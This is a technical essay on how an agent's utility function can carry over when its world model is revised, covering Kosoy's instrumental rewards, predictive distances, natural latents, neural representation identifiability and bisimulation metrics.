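Kosoy's instrumental reward function is a continuous affine function $R$ on the space of infinite instrumental states. She requires it to be affine because no observation can distinguish a weighted average of instrumental states from a lottery between them, and an agent that maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. In a particular model, the utility of a hidden state is the value of $R$ at the corresponding instrumental state.

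This satisfies a strong form of the continuity requirement, in which a single threshold $\delta$ works for every model. The space is compact, and a continuous function on a compact metric space is uniformly continuous. The expected time before a room cools, $1/p$ in the earlier heater example, fails the requirement because it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Revising the model repeatedly causes no drift, since $R$ stays fixed and the agent never translates the result of an earlier translation.

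Theorem 1 in Kosoy's essay characterizes these functions in terms of experiments. An experiment consists of a policy that may stop and a bounded score for each history at which it can stop. The policy must stop with probability 1 in every possible environment, including those the agent considers absurd. By the theorem, the expected score of any such experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state at which the experiment begins, and every continuous affine function arises this way. So an agent can have a reward of this kind exactly when some experiment that is sure to end would give an unbiased estimate of it.

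An agent that values a warm room at 1 and a cold one at 0 in the old heater model can wait for one step and score $18/7$ (about 2.57) if the thermometer shows 20° and $-2/7$ (about −0.29) if it shows 15°. Neither score equals 1 or 0, but the average score equals the agent's value for the room. In a warm room the average is $0.45 \times 18/7 - 0.55 \times 2/7 = 1$, and in a cold room it is $0.1 \times 18/7 - 0.9 \times 2/7 = 0$.

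An experiment may also have no maximum length. Suppose the agent waits and, after each reading, stops with probability 0.1. It scores 1 if the last reading was 20° and 0 otherwise. The experiment takes ten readings on average and estimates the discounted share of 20° readings, where each reading counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. "Wait until the thermometer shows 20°" is not an allowed experiment, because in some environments the thermometer never shows 20°.

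The proof relies on compactness in both directions. If an experiment stops with probability 1 in every environment, the chance that it runs for more than $n$ steps goes to zero uniformly across environments. Two environments that agree closely on the first $n$ steps therefore give nearly the same average score. In the other direction, Kosoy approximates $R$ by functions of the first few steps, then adds corrections that depend on more and more steps. The experiment picks one of these terms with probability proportional to its size and measures only that term.

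The agent can receive the reward without performing the experiment. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser that shapes scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers. Opening the box's shutter shows the metal but ruins its shape, so the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time. It values the clips it would have seen by opening it, which an agent that values only its percepts cannot do.

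### Coins and the long run

Predictions can also be turned into a distance by taking the total variation over the entire infinite future, which, unlike $d_\lambda$, counts late disagreements in full. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) obtains this distance as the limit of the total variation distances over $k$ steps. These never decrease as $k$ grows, and their limit can be much larger than any early term.

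Suppose two models of a coin give heads a probability of 0.5 and $0.5 + \delta$. For $\delta = 0.001$, the total variation distance between them is 0.001 for one toss, about 0.008 for 100 tosses, 0.08 for 10,000, 0.68 for a million and 0.998 for ten million. Over the infinite run, the distance is exactly 1 for every positive $\delta$, because the long-run share of heads is certain to be 0.5 under one model and $0.5 + \delta$ under the other. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on when forecasts come to agree, gives an example with a larger gap, in which coins with probabilities 0.30 and 0.75 differ by 0.45 on the next toss and by 1 on the whole future.

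Under $d_\lambda$, the distance between the two coins shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, it is about 0.0034.

Suppose an agent assigns 1 to a sequence if the long-run share of heads is above one half, and 0 otherwise. The fair coin is then worth 0 and the coin with $0.5 + \delta$ is worth 1, however small $\delta$ is. This is a jump under $d_\lambda$ but not under infinite total variation, where the two models are at distance 1 for every $\delta > 0$. No bounded value can jump under infinite total variation, because a lemma in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that expected values on a scale from 0 to 1 differ by at most the total variation between the predictions.

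This guarantee is nearly empty, so it is a weak argument for infinite total variation. Any two different coins are at distance 1, which makes every translation continuous on the family of coins. Infinite total variation also fails to reflect learning. In an example from QuantEcon, an agent starts with a smooth prior over a coin's bias and updates on each toss. Its forecast of the next toss converges to the truth, but its forecast of the whole future stays at distance 1 from the truth after any number of tosses, because the agent never gives positive probability to the exact bias.

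The forecasts of two such agents do converge. In QuantEcon's simulation, a sceptic and an optimist watch the same coin, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins explains results like this. Forecasts of the whole future merge if one agent's model is true and the other agent gives positive probability to every event that the first does. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) stresses that the forecasts become close even for events such as a limiting share of heads of exactly one half. But it isn't enough for the two models to rule out the same finite sequences. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two coins, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 of heads, that can produce exactly the same finite sequences but are certain to differ in their long-run share of heads.

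Small differences are harmless if they shrink fast enough. QuantEcon compares sensors whose readings follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the two models' means differ by $c/m$ at step $m$, the infinite total variation stays below 1 and falls to zero over time. If they differ by $c/\sqrt{m}$, it stays at 1, even though the disagreement about each successive reading also shrinks to zero.

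A less abrupt goal can still produce a jump in value. If the agent values the long-run share of heads itself, the value changes by only $\delta$ between the two coins. But another model may predict a fair coin for $n$ tosses and heads ever after. As $n$ grows, this model approaches the fair coin under $d_\lambda$, while its long-run share of heads stays at 1 and the fair coin's is 1/2. The same problem arises for goals about permanence. An agent that wants a bridge never to collapse gives the value 1 to a model in which collapse is impossible and 0 to one with a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse each day, because collapse is then certain over an infinite future.

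No experiment that is sure to end can estimate such goals, so Kosoy's theory excludes them. This seems to be a drawback, because people care whether some losses are permanent. For an agent that discounts the future, however, $d_\lambda$ loses nothing important. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the effect of ignoring everything after a given horizon is at most the share of the discount weight beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight beyond 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. The two coins with $\delta = 0.001$ are about 0.025 apart over 1,000 tosses, so no discounted value on a scale from 0 to 1 can differ between them by much more than that. The discounted share of heads differs by only 0.001.

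### Observations that the old model excluded

The Kullback-Leibler divergence also fails as a predictive distance, because the divergence from the new model to the old one is infinite whenever the new model gives any positive probability to an observation that the old one excluded. Suppose the old model gives a reading of 25° on the thermometer a probability of zero, and the new one gives it a probability of one in a billion. The total variation distance for one reading is one billionth, but the divergence is infinite.

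Discoveries are often events that the old model ruled out. The distance between the old and new models is then infinite, so the revision never counts as small and the continuity requirement does not apply to it. Measuring the distance in the other direction makes it finite in this case, but infinite for revisions that remove a possibility.

De Blanc's score has the same problem. He treats the columns of each model's matrices as the true distributions and the translated columns as approximations. If a new state can produce a reading that no old state can, every mixture of old states gives that reading probability zero. The score is infinite for every map $\varphi$, so minimising it doesn't distinguish good maps from bad ones.

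An agent can avoid an infinite divergence by never ruling out any history completely. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities that the new and the old model give to a history $x$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that if $Q(x) \ge c\,P(x)$ for all histories, the divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is at most $-\log c$. So if the old model is a mixture that gives the new one a weight of 0.01, the divergence is at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, over any number of steps. But this requires the agent to have thought of the new model beforehand, which it has not done in the harder cases. Total variation does not require this, because it is always finite.

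### Models that no experiment can tell apart

The main objection to all predictive distances is that they put empirically equivalent models, which give the same predictions under every policy, at distance zero. An agent with continuous values therefore can't care about any difference between such models. For example, it can't care whether the coin in the sealed box shows heads. It also can't care whether a hidden coin landed yesterday or will be tossed only when the box opens, even though there may be no bisimulation that pairs the states of those two models.

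The sealed coins matter little, but the diamond maximiser is a more important case. A world of quantum physics and a world in which a huge classical computer simulates quantum physics for the agent's webcam can produce identical observations forever. The programmers want diamonds in the first world, but may not care at all about simulated diamonds in the second. No instrumental reward function can express this difference in what they value.

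The delusion box is another hard case. If the agent can remove the box, the experiment that defines its reward can begin by removing it, which improves on valuing the readings themselves. But if the agent installs a box that it can never remove or detect, and the box shows a warm room for ever, it enters the same instrumental state as an agent whose room really is warm for ever, so it must get the same reward.

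Kosoy accepts indifference of this kind and argues that the alternative is worse. Her Example 1 has three states with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, two actions and only one possible observation. The agent starts in the state worth 0.5. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the state worth 1 and the second to the state worth 0. Under the other, the actions are swapped. Since the observation never varies, the agent can't learn which hypothesis is true. If it thinks they are equally likely, it expects 0.5 per step forever, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1 at every step after the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected total rewards are 50 and 99.5. The loss isn't caused by an irreversible trap, because the agent could correct its mistake at any time. Kosoy compares the agent to an Alice who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition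 affect nothing else in the world.

Kosoy shows that replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed, keeps the expected utility of every policy the same. But it doesn't preserve regret, the shortfall against an agent that knows the true environment, because that better-informed agent would then have to act as if it didn't know the hidden reward. The loss of 49.5 therefore no longer counts as regret, even though the agent's expected utility hasn't improved.

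Example 1 shows convincingly that nobody can promise an agent will do well at a goal about which it can get no evidence. It is less convincing about what an agent may value, because the agent in the example has coherent preferences and only lacks a way to act on them better than by chance. If an agent has reason to favour one of two equivalent hypotheses, for instance because one is far simpler, a goal that distinguishes them can guide its choices. The diamond maximiser's programmers would presumably want it to rely on such reasons.

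Kosoy herself describes a case in which indifference gives the wrong answer. A bodyguard robot might have to block bullets with its own body to save a person. If death means that the robot receives one special observation forever, all deaths are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. The robot therefore can't prefer a death after which the person escapes to one after which the person also dies. Such preferences are neither rare nor absurd, since people who write wills have them.

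Theories of general agents that treat a hypothesis's missing probability as the agent's death also fix the value of dying in advance. One definition of value in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assigns zero to any future in which the agent dies, ignoring even the rewards it collects before death. Wyeth and Hutter describe earlier work that models death as a permanent state of zero reward and finds suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are negative. The fixed value of dying therefore affects behaviour even when the agent has no wishes about the world after its death.

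Kosoy considers several remedies. The robot might model itself as a ghost that keeps observing the world after death but cannot affect it. A preference for simple hypotheses could produce this belief, for example if a camera's view of a room has a natural continuation past the robot's shutdown, but Kosoy calls the construct very fragile. Alternatively, the theory could allow many dead states with the same observations and different rewards, but then the agent would no longer be guaranteed to learn to do well. She prefers to add an external advisor who knows which actions are irreversible. Rewards could then be arbitrary in dead states but would still have to depend on observable consequences in living ones. She finds it plausible that a guarantee can be proved for this arrangement, but leaves the proof to future work.

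The last two proposals both give up the principle that equal predictions require equal values, at least for the dead. The case against the Flying Spaghetti Monster can therefore no longer be that valuing the unobservable makes no sense. It can only be a practical recommendation that goals be observable where possible, so that the agent can learn to achieve them. Predictive distance suits agents designed according to that recommendation but is too coarse for any others. How much it misses depends partly on whether models with equal predictions must share some of their latent variables. According to the theory of natural latents, they must under certain conditions.

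### From one model to all models

An instrumental reward function is defined for every model, but a programmer will usually start with utilities for the states of one familiar model. Kosoy asks how to extend those utilities to the whole space, and doubts that de Blanc's method does so. If the future of one state is a lottery between the futures of two others, an affine reward must give that state the corresponding weighted average of their rewards. She sees no reason why a map chosen by de Blanc's criterion would satisfy this condition.

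A small example confirms the doubt. Let the old model have a cold and a warm state that never change, with utilities 0 and 1 and an exact thermometer. The new model adds an unsettled state, which shows 15° now and becomes permanently cold or permanently warm at the next step with equal probability. From the next reading on, it is an even lottery between cold and warm, so an affine reward must give it 0.5. Suppose $\varphi$ maps it to warm with probability $q$ and to cold with probability $1 - q$. If the agent has a single action, the part of de Blanc's score that depends on $q$ is

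$$-\log(1 - q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log q,$$

where the first term comes from the current reading and the rest from the transition. The minimum is at $q = 0.25$, so the translated utility is 0.25. If the agent has two actions with identical effects, the transition counts twice and the utility becomes 0.33.

The methods give different results because de Blanc's score includes the thermometer's current reading, while an instrumental state contains only its later readings. Kosoy also defines a broader class of semi-instrumental rewards, which may depend on past observations too and could reproduce the 0.25. But she points out that such rewards can make any policy optimal, so they barely restrict what counts as pursuing a goal.

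Even without de Blanc's map, the old utilities don't determine the extension. In the original heater model, waiting for one step gave an unbiased test of whether the room was warm. Heating for one step gives another, if the agent scores $17/7$ (about 2.43) for 20° and $-33/7$ (about −4.71) for 15°. Both tests average 1 in a warm room and 0 in a cold one. Suppose the agent then discovers that a room can be insulated, so that it stays warm without heating and shows 20° with probability 0.8 after either action. An insulated warm room is worth 1 by the heating test and 2 by the waiting test. The old utilities didn't distinguish being warm from staying warm, so they don't determine which of them the agent valued.

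Kosoy suggests choosing the extension that varies least across the space. Among rewards that depend on one reading in the heater example, this rule selects the waiting test, because waiting separates warm from cold more sharply and so needs a gentler slope. The agent would then value insulation at 2 only because waiting was the more informative experiment. If heating and waiting separated the two states equally well, the rule would produce a tie, because every weighted average of the two tests would vary equally little. Kosoy attributes such ties to the geometry of the space, whose natural distances don't come from an inner product (the structure that gives ordinary space its angles and unique perpendicular projections).

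She also suggests preferring the simplest extension, measured by the length of the shortest program that computes both the experiment and its score, or averaging over random extensions drawn from a distribution that favours short programs. This requires the experiment and its score to be computable, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short command for "heat" and a long one for "wait", the insulated room could be worth 1 after all.

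## When equal predictions force shared concepts

Two world models with the same predictions are at predictive distance zero, but their latent variables may have nothing in common. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) credit W. V. O. Quine with popularising this problem. But in practice, concepts often converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do if they had to search through every possible meaning. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which a latent variable, such as the temperature of a gas, must reappear in any model that makes the same predictions. Under those conditions, a utility function defined on that variable can carry over to the other models.

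### Mediation and redundancy

Their setting has two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as instrument readings at two ends of a container of gas. The old and new models give the pair the same joint distribution but use different latents, $\Lambda$ in the old and $\Gamma$ in the new.

A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent given its value. The latent then contains all the information that one observable gives about the other. A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with probability 1. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

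Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is approximately redundant, because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of it. Temperature also approximately mediates between chunks that are far apart, because molecular motion is chaotic and leaves their detailed states approximately independent once the temperature is known.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose $\Gamma$ mediates and $\Lambda$ is redundant. Given a value $\gamma$ of $\Gamma$, the observables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are always equal, and independent variables that are always equal must be constant. Each $\gamma$ therefore determines a single value of $\Lambda$, which we can call $\varphi(\gamma)$. This map runs from new to old, as de Blanc's does, and $U \circ \varphi$ is the translated utility function. Only one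 map is possible, so there is no score to minimise.

This partly answers de Blanc's case of the agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the quantum model predicts the same readings as the old model at both ends of the region, and its latents explain why those readings are correlated, then its latents determine the temperature. The observables have to be readings, though, rather than the positions of the atoms in the left half, because the quantum model may have no such positions.

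Conversely, only natural latents come with this guarantee. A new model could use a copy of $X_1$ or a copy of $X_2$ as its latent, since either one trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. So for every possible $\Gamma$ to determine $\Lambda$, each observable must determine $\Lambda$, which is redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell assume from the start that $\Lambda$ mediates. Without that assumption a constant would qualify, since anything determines a constant. The guarantee must hold for every new model, including those that just copy an observable, so a particular new model may still determine a latent that isn't natural.

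Redundancy is a demanding condition for something an agent values, because it requires that the agent could determine the latent from either observable alone. Which side of a coin faces up in a sealed box doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the difference between real and simulated diamonds when the observations are identical.

### Errors in the conditions

In the approximate version, the mediation error is the mutual information $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Gamma)$, the number of bits that the observables still reveal about each other once $\Gamma$ is known. The redundancy errors are the conditional entropies $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing one observable. The theorem becomes

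$$H(\Lambda \mid \Gamma) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Lambda \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda \mid X_2).$$

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short proof from standard inequalities. One can argue as follows. Given $\Gamma$, learning $X_1$ would leave at most $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ of the uncertainty about $\Lambda$. It would remove $I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid \Gamma)$, which is at most the information $\Lambda$ and $X_2$ together give about $X_1$ when $\Gamma$ is known. $X_2$ contributes the mediation error to that information, and $\Lambda$ adds at most $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$.

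An earlier version of the theory let latents contain their own random noise. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that the argument then also required the assumption that the two latents were related only through the data. Requiring latents to have low entropy given the observables makes that assumption unnecessary.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin in two batches of 1000 and notes the median of each, which is in effect the side that came up more often. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell's statement of the theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice, which guarantees that the bias determines the first batch's median to within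 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately gives 0.058, and a direct calculation gives about 0.041. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. The median is redundant, which is all the theorem requires of it, but it isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate. Once we know that heads won the first batch, the margin still gives more information about the second.

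The bound is a form of continuity in the errors. As the errors shrink to zero, so does the uncertainty about the old latent, at a linear rate that doesn't depend on how many values the latents can take. The bound requires both models to give the observables exactly the same distribution, so their predictive distance on these observables is always zero. It therefore doesn't yet establish continuity in the distance between models.

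### From bits to utilities

Suppose the utility function assigns each value of $\Lambda$ a number from 0 to 1. The translation can give each $\gamma$ the utility of the most probable value of $\Lambda$. If that value has probability $1 - e$, the entropy is at least $2e$ bits. Averaged over $\gamma$, the probability that the translation picks the wrong value is therefore at most $H(\Lambda \mid \Gamma)/2$. A wrong value changes the utility by at most 1, so the average error in utility has the same bound. For the median, this bound is 0.029. If the utility function is unbounded, low entropy does not limit the average error, because a rare mistake can change the utility by an arbitrarily large amount.

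If the heater agent's room stays either cold or warm, with equal probability, one thermometer reading leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about which. When each observable is a single reading, the bound is 1.2 bits, which is useless for a variable that contains only one bit. When each observable is ten readings, the uncertainty falls to 0.016 bits. The latent of any new model, if it mediates between the two observables, then determines whether the room is warm to within 0.032 bits, and the translated utility is off by at most 0.016 on average.

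That average is over the agent's current beliefs, but the agent's actions can change what is typical. Suppose an agent wants heads to win the first batch. The translation from bias to median works well because few coins are nearly fair. If the agent starts making fair coins, the bias gives almost no information about the median, and the translation is wrong about half the time. More generally, if a policy makes no outcome more than $c$ times as probable as before, the bound on the error grows by a factor of at most $c$.

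### How natural a latent can be

An exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given the value of some function that can be computed from either one. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows that a little noise can break this condition. If $X_1$ is a fair bit and $X_2$ is a copy of it, the bit itself is a natural latent. If the copy is replaced with a fresh random bit one percent of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but every combination of values is possible, so only a constant can be computed with certainty from both.

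Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), finds the smallest possible errors for two normally distributed observables with correlation $\rho$. It measures redundancy error as the information one observable adds about the latent when the other is already known, which is never more than Wentworth and Lorell's conditional entropy. If the latent mediates exactly, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \rho)$ bits. This bound is 0.46 bits for $\rho = 0.9$ and approaches half a bit as $\rho$ approaches 1. At $\rho = 1$ it drops to zero, because the observables are then identical and either can serve as the latent. Allowing some mediation error lowers the bound, but the largest of the three errors is still at least 0.18 bits for $\rho = 0.9$, or about 0.21 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

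The same half bit appears for a die of unknown bias. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias as an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. But adding a second run of equal length halves the variance of the estimate, which is worth half a bit however long the runs are. The two estimates get closer as the runs get longer, but the error in bits stays the same because it measures their disagreement relative to their precision. An agent whose utility changes gently with the bias, or with a temperature, can ignore such a disagreement, so the distance between the estimates is a better measure than bits for that agent.

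### Splitting the observables

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the two models agree on how to divide the observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$. This choice affects which concepts carry over. Suppose a house has two accurate thermometers in the kitchen and two in the bedroom, and the room temperatures are independent. If each observable contains one thermometer from each room, the pair of temperatures is a natural latent, and every mediator determines both. If instead $X_1$ contains both kitchen thermometers and $X_2$ both bedroom thermometers, the observables are independent. A constant latent then mediates between them, so the theorem doesn't force the new model to represent either temperature.

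Dividing the data into fewer, larger observables tends to give better bounds. If each of 1000 rolls is a separate observable, the proven error grows with the number of rolls, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two halves. The choice of grouping is part of the wider question of whether a distance depends arbitrarily on the choice of variables.

### Disagreement about the observables

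A revised model usually changes some predictions. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the old and new distributions over the observables, with $D(P \,\|\, Q) = \delta$ bits, and suppose the new latent $\Gamma$ mediates exactly under $Q$. A lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix implies that if the observables follow $P$ and the agent infers $\Gamma$ from them using the new model, the mediation error is at most $\delta$. The bound on $H(\Lambda \mid \Gamma)$ then grows by only $\delta$.

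This fails when mediation is only approximate. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million bits. In one distribution the output equals the input, and in the other the two are independent. One agent assigns probability $2^{-50}$ to the second distribution and the rest to the first, and the other agent does the reverse. The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction. The million-bit message is an extremely good natural latent for the first agent, and an empty latent is just as good for the second. Their concepts therefore differ by a million bits, and lengthening the channel can make this gap exponentially larger than the divergence.

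But fifty bits is a large disagreement. The total variation distance between the two predictions is almost 1, so the example doesn't show that nearly equal predictions can lead to different concepts. A variant does show this, with both observables including a flag for whether the channel works. The old model assigns probability 0.001 to a working channel, and the new model assigns it one in a billion. The divergence from old to new is only 0.02 bits. In the new model, an empty latent mediates with an error of 0.001 bits. In the old model, the flag together with any message that gets through is exactly redundant, but the empty latent supplies none of its roughly 1000 bits of entropy.

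This matters much less for a bounded utility function. Using the empty latent amounts to assuming the channel is broken, which is wrong with probability 0.001, so a utility between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.001 on average.

That suggests replacing bits with probabilities. Let the old latent be $f_1(X_1)$, let $r$ be the probability under $P$ that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ differ, and let $t$ be the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. Suppose $\Gamma$ mediates exactly. Given $\gamma$, two independent readings of a latent can't agree more often than its most probable value occurs. Guessing that value therefore fails, under $Q$, no more often than the readings differ, which is at most $r + t$. Going back to the old probabilities costs at most another $t$. If the mediation error is $\varepsilon$ bits, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of the divergence,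 adds one more term:

$$\text{average error in utility} \;\le\; r + 2t + \sqrt{0.35\,\varepsilon}.$$

If both conditions hold exactly, this is a Lipschitz bound in total variation, with $K = 2$. For the heater agent, a batch of ten readings counts as warm if at least five show 20°. The two batches then disagree with probability 0.008. If a new model mediates exactly and its predictions for the twenty readings differ by 0.01, the utility changes by at most 0.028 on average.

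The original post considers other repairs, such as building the latent by resampling, which means drawing each observable again given the others. In the channel example, the agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but what each value implies about the observables differs by only about 100 bits. A similar bound holds in general, though it weakens as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) adds that if a latent stays approximately natural when a mixture's weights change, it is also approximately natural for each component. A commenter on the channel example questioned whether a repair is needed, since one compact experiment can rightly overturn a theory.

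### Learned representations

A similar result, called an identifiability theorem, holds for some neural networks. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of networks that includes language models and many image classifiers. For an input $x$, the network computes a vector $f(x)$, its representation, and gives each label $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))$, where $g(y)$ is a vector for that label. Suppose two such networks, with representations $f$ and $f'$, give the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors satisfy a diversity condition (roughly, that they span the whole space). Then $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$. A utility that is a linear function of one representation is therefore also a linear function of the other.

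When two networks' predictions are only close in Kullback-Leibler divergence, their representations need not be even approximately linearly related. In the paper's counterexample, one network places each input near the vector of its correct label, and a second network rearranges the labels along with their inputs. As the label vectors get longer, both networks assign almost all the probability to the same labels, but no linear map relates their representations. When the length rises from 3 to 18, the divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeds 0.001. The networks' predictions differ only in how they rank very improbable labels, and the divergence gives those labels almost no weight.

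The paper reports a similar rearrangement in two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One puts trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other puts them between automobiles and horses. But the divergence between the two classifiers is about 1.1, which is too large for their predictions to count as nearly equal. They are evidence only that classifiers with similar performance can have different representations.

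A distance that gives improbable labels more weight restores continuity. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use $d_{\text{logit}}$, the root mean square difference between the networks' centred scores $f(x) \cdot g(y)$. They prove that if a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the representation) recovers a concept such as a bird's crest colour from the first network, then some linear probe recovers it from the second with a divergence of at most $c\, d_{\text{logit}}^2$, where $c$ depends on the first network and its probe. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected value of a utility between 0 and 1 on the concept then changes by at most $\sqrt{c/2}\; d_{\text{logit}}$ on average, which is a Lipschitz bound for values defined on a latent concept.

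The divergence can replace the logit distance only if no label's probability falls below some $p_{\min} > 0$. In that case $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is at most $4 (\log p_{\min})^2 / p_{\min}$ times the divergence. For a language model with 50,000 possible next tokens, $p_{\min}$ can't exceed 0.00002, so the factor is more than 20 million.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained student networks to copy a teacher's outputs on synthetic images of birds. When students minimised the divergence, a linear probe recovered the birds' attributes only slightly better than chance, which was 3%. When students minimised absolute differences in scores, the probe's accuracy came within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher. But these students also reached a lower divergence than the ones trained to minimise it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the choice of distance from the effect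 of how well the training worked.

These theorems cover only the last layer before the output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show how much representations further inside can vary, using networks that compute $W_2 W_1 x$. Replacing $W_1$ by $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2 Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged for any invertible $Q$, but can change which items lie close together in the hidden layer. A linear utility can still be expressed after this change, but one based on similarity between items may not be preserved. Two networks with the same outputs can also keep different information that is irrelevant to the task, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows more generally. If the agent values something that only one network keeps, no map can recover it from the other network.

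Braun and colleagues find that making a network robust to noise in its weights removes this freedom, but making it robust to noise in its inputs doesn't. When the network is robust to weight noise, the similarities between items in the hidden layer depend only on the training data.

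## Distance measured by matching states

Two models that make the same predictions can have hidden states that work differently, and an agent that assigns utilities to hidden states may want a distance that reflects this. One such distance pairs each state of one model with a state of the other, and treats the models as close if paired states look alike and lead to states that are also paired. The pairing also suggests a way to translate utilities, which is to give each state in the new model the utility of its partner in the old one.

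### Bisimulation

The exact version of this idea is bisimulation, from theoretical computer science. A bisimulation sorts states into groups so that any two states in the same group have the same label, such as a sensor reading or reward, and, under every action, the same probability of moving into each group. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. To compare two models, one pools their states and sorts them together.

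The bisimilar states can be found by splitting groups. The procedure starts with one group of states per label and splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some group, until no such group remains. Programs that verify probabilistic systems use it to shrink large models, since bisimilar states can replace one another.

*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) describes bisimulation as the strongest of the many equivalences considered in concurrency theory (the theory of interacting processes). When the labels are sensor readings, bisimilar states give the same predictions under every policy, but states with the same predictions need not be bisimilar. For example, suppose that in one model a hidden coin lands at step 1, and a screen shows the result from step 2 onwards. In a second model, the screen works the same way, but the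 coin doesn't land until step 2. An observer can't tell the models apart. But at step 1 the first model is either in a state that is certain to lead to heads on the screen or in one that is certain to lead to tails, and the second model has no such states at that step.

### Why an exact relation is too brittle

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) shows the weakness of bisimulation with an example that has a single action and four states, $s$, $t$, $u$ and $v$, each labelled with its reward. If every reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If $v$ has even a tiny reward, it is no longer bisimilar to the others, and $s$ and $t$ remain bisimilar only if they lead to $v$ with exactly the same probability. A difference in the ninth decimal place is enough to make them non-bisimilar, although their values to the agent are almost identical. People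 usually estimate such probabilities from data, so two estimates will hardly ever agree exactly.

De Blanc's test case has the same problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and stays put if it moves against an end wall. It sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Moving left three times from the right end takes it to the left end in the old model but not in the new one, so the two right ends are not bisimilar. Similar tests distinguish every cell of the short corridor from every cell of the long one, and would do the same for corridors of 100 and 101 cells. Exact bisimulation therefore matches no states between two models that most people would call nearly identical.

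### A recursive distance between states

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replace the yes-or-no relation with a number. They work with Markov decision processes, in which the agent can see the current state and receives a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The distance between two states of one process is

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( c_R\, |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big).$$

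The first term compares the immediate rewards. The second uses the Wasserstein distance $W_d$ to compare the two distributions over next states. Ferns and colleagues describe it as a shipping problem, in which probability is moved between states and $d$ is the distance it travels. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ set the relative importance of rewards and transitions. Because the definition takes the maximum over actions, two states are close only if every action has similar results in both.

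The distance $d$ appears on both sides of the equation because whether two next states are close depends on where they lead. To solve the equation, one sets all distances to zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. The first round compares immediate rewards, the second also compares rewards one step later, and so on. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $c_R + c_T \le 1$, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $c_T^n$. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

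Let $V^*(s)$ be the optimal value of $s$, meaning the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and acts as well as possible. Ferns and colleagues prove that if $c_T$ is at least the discount factor $\gamma$, then

$$c_R\,|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le d(s,s').$$

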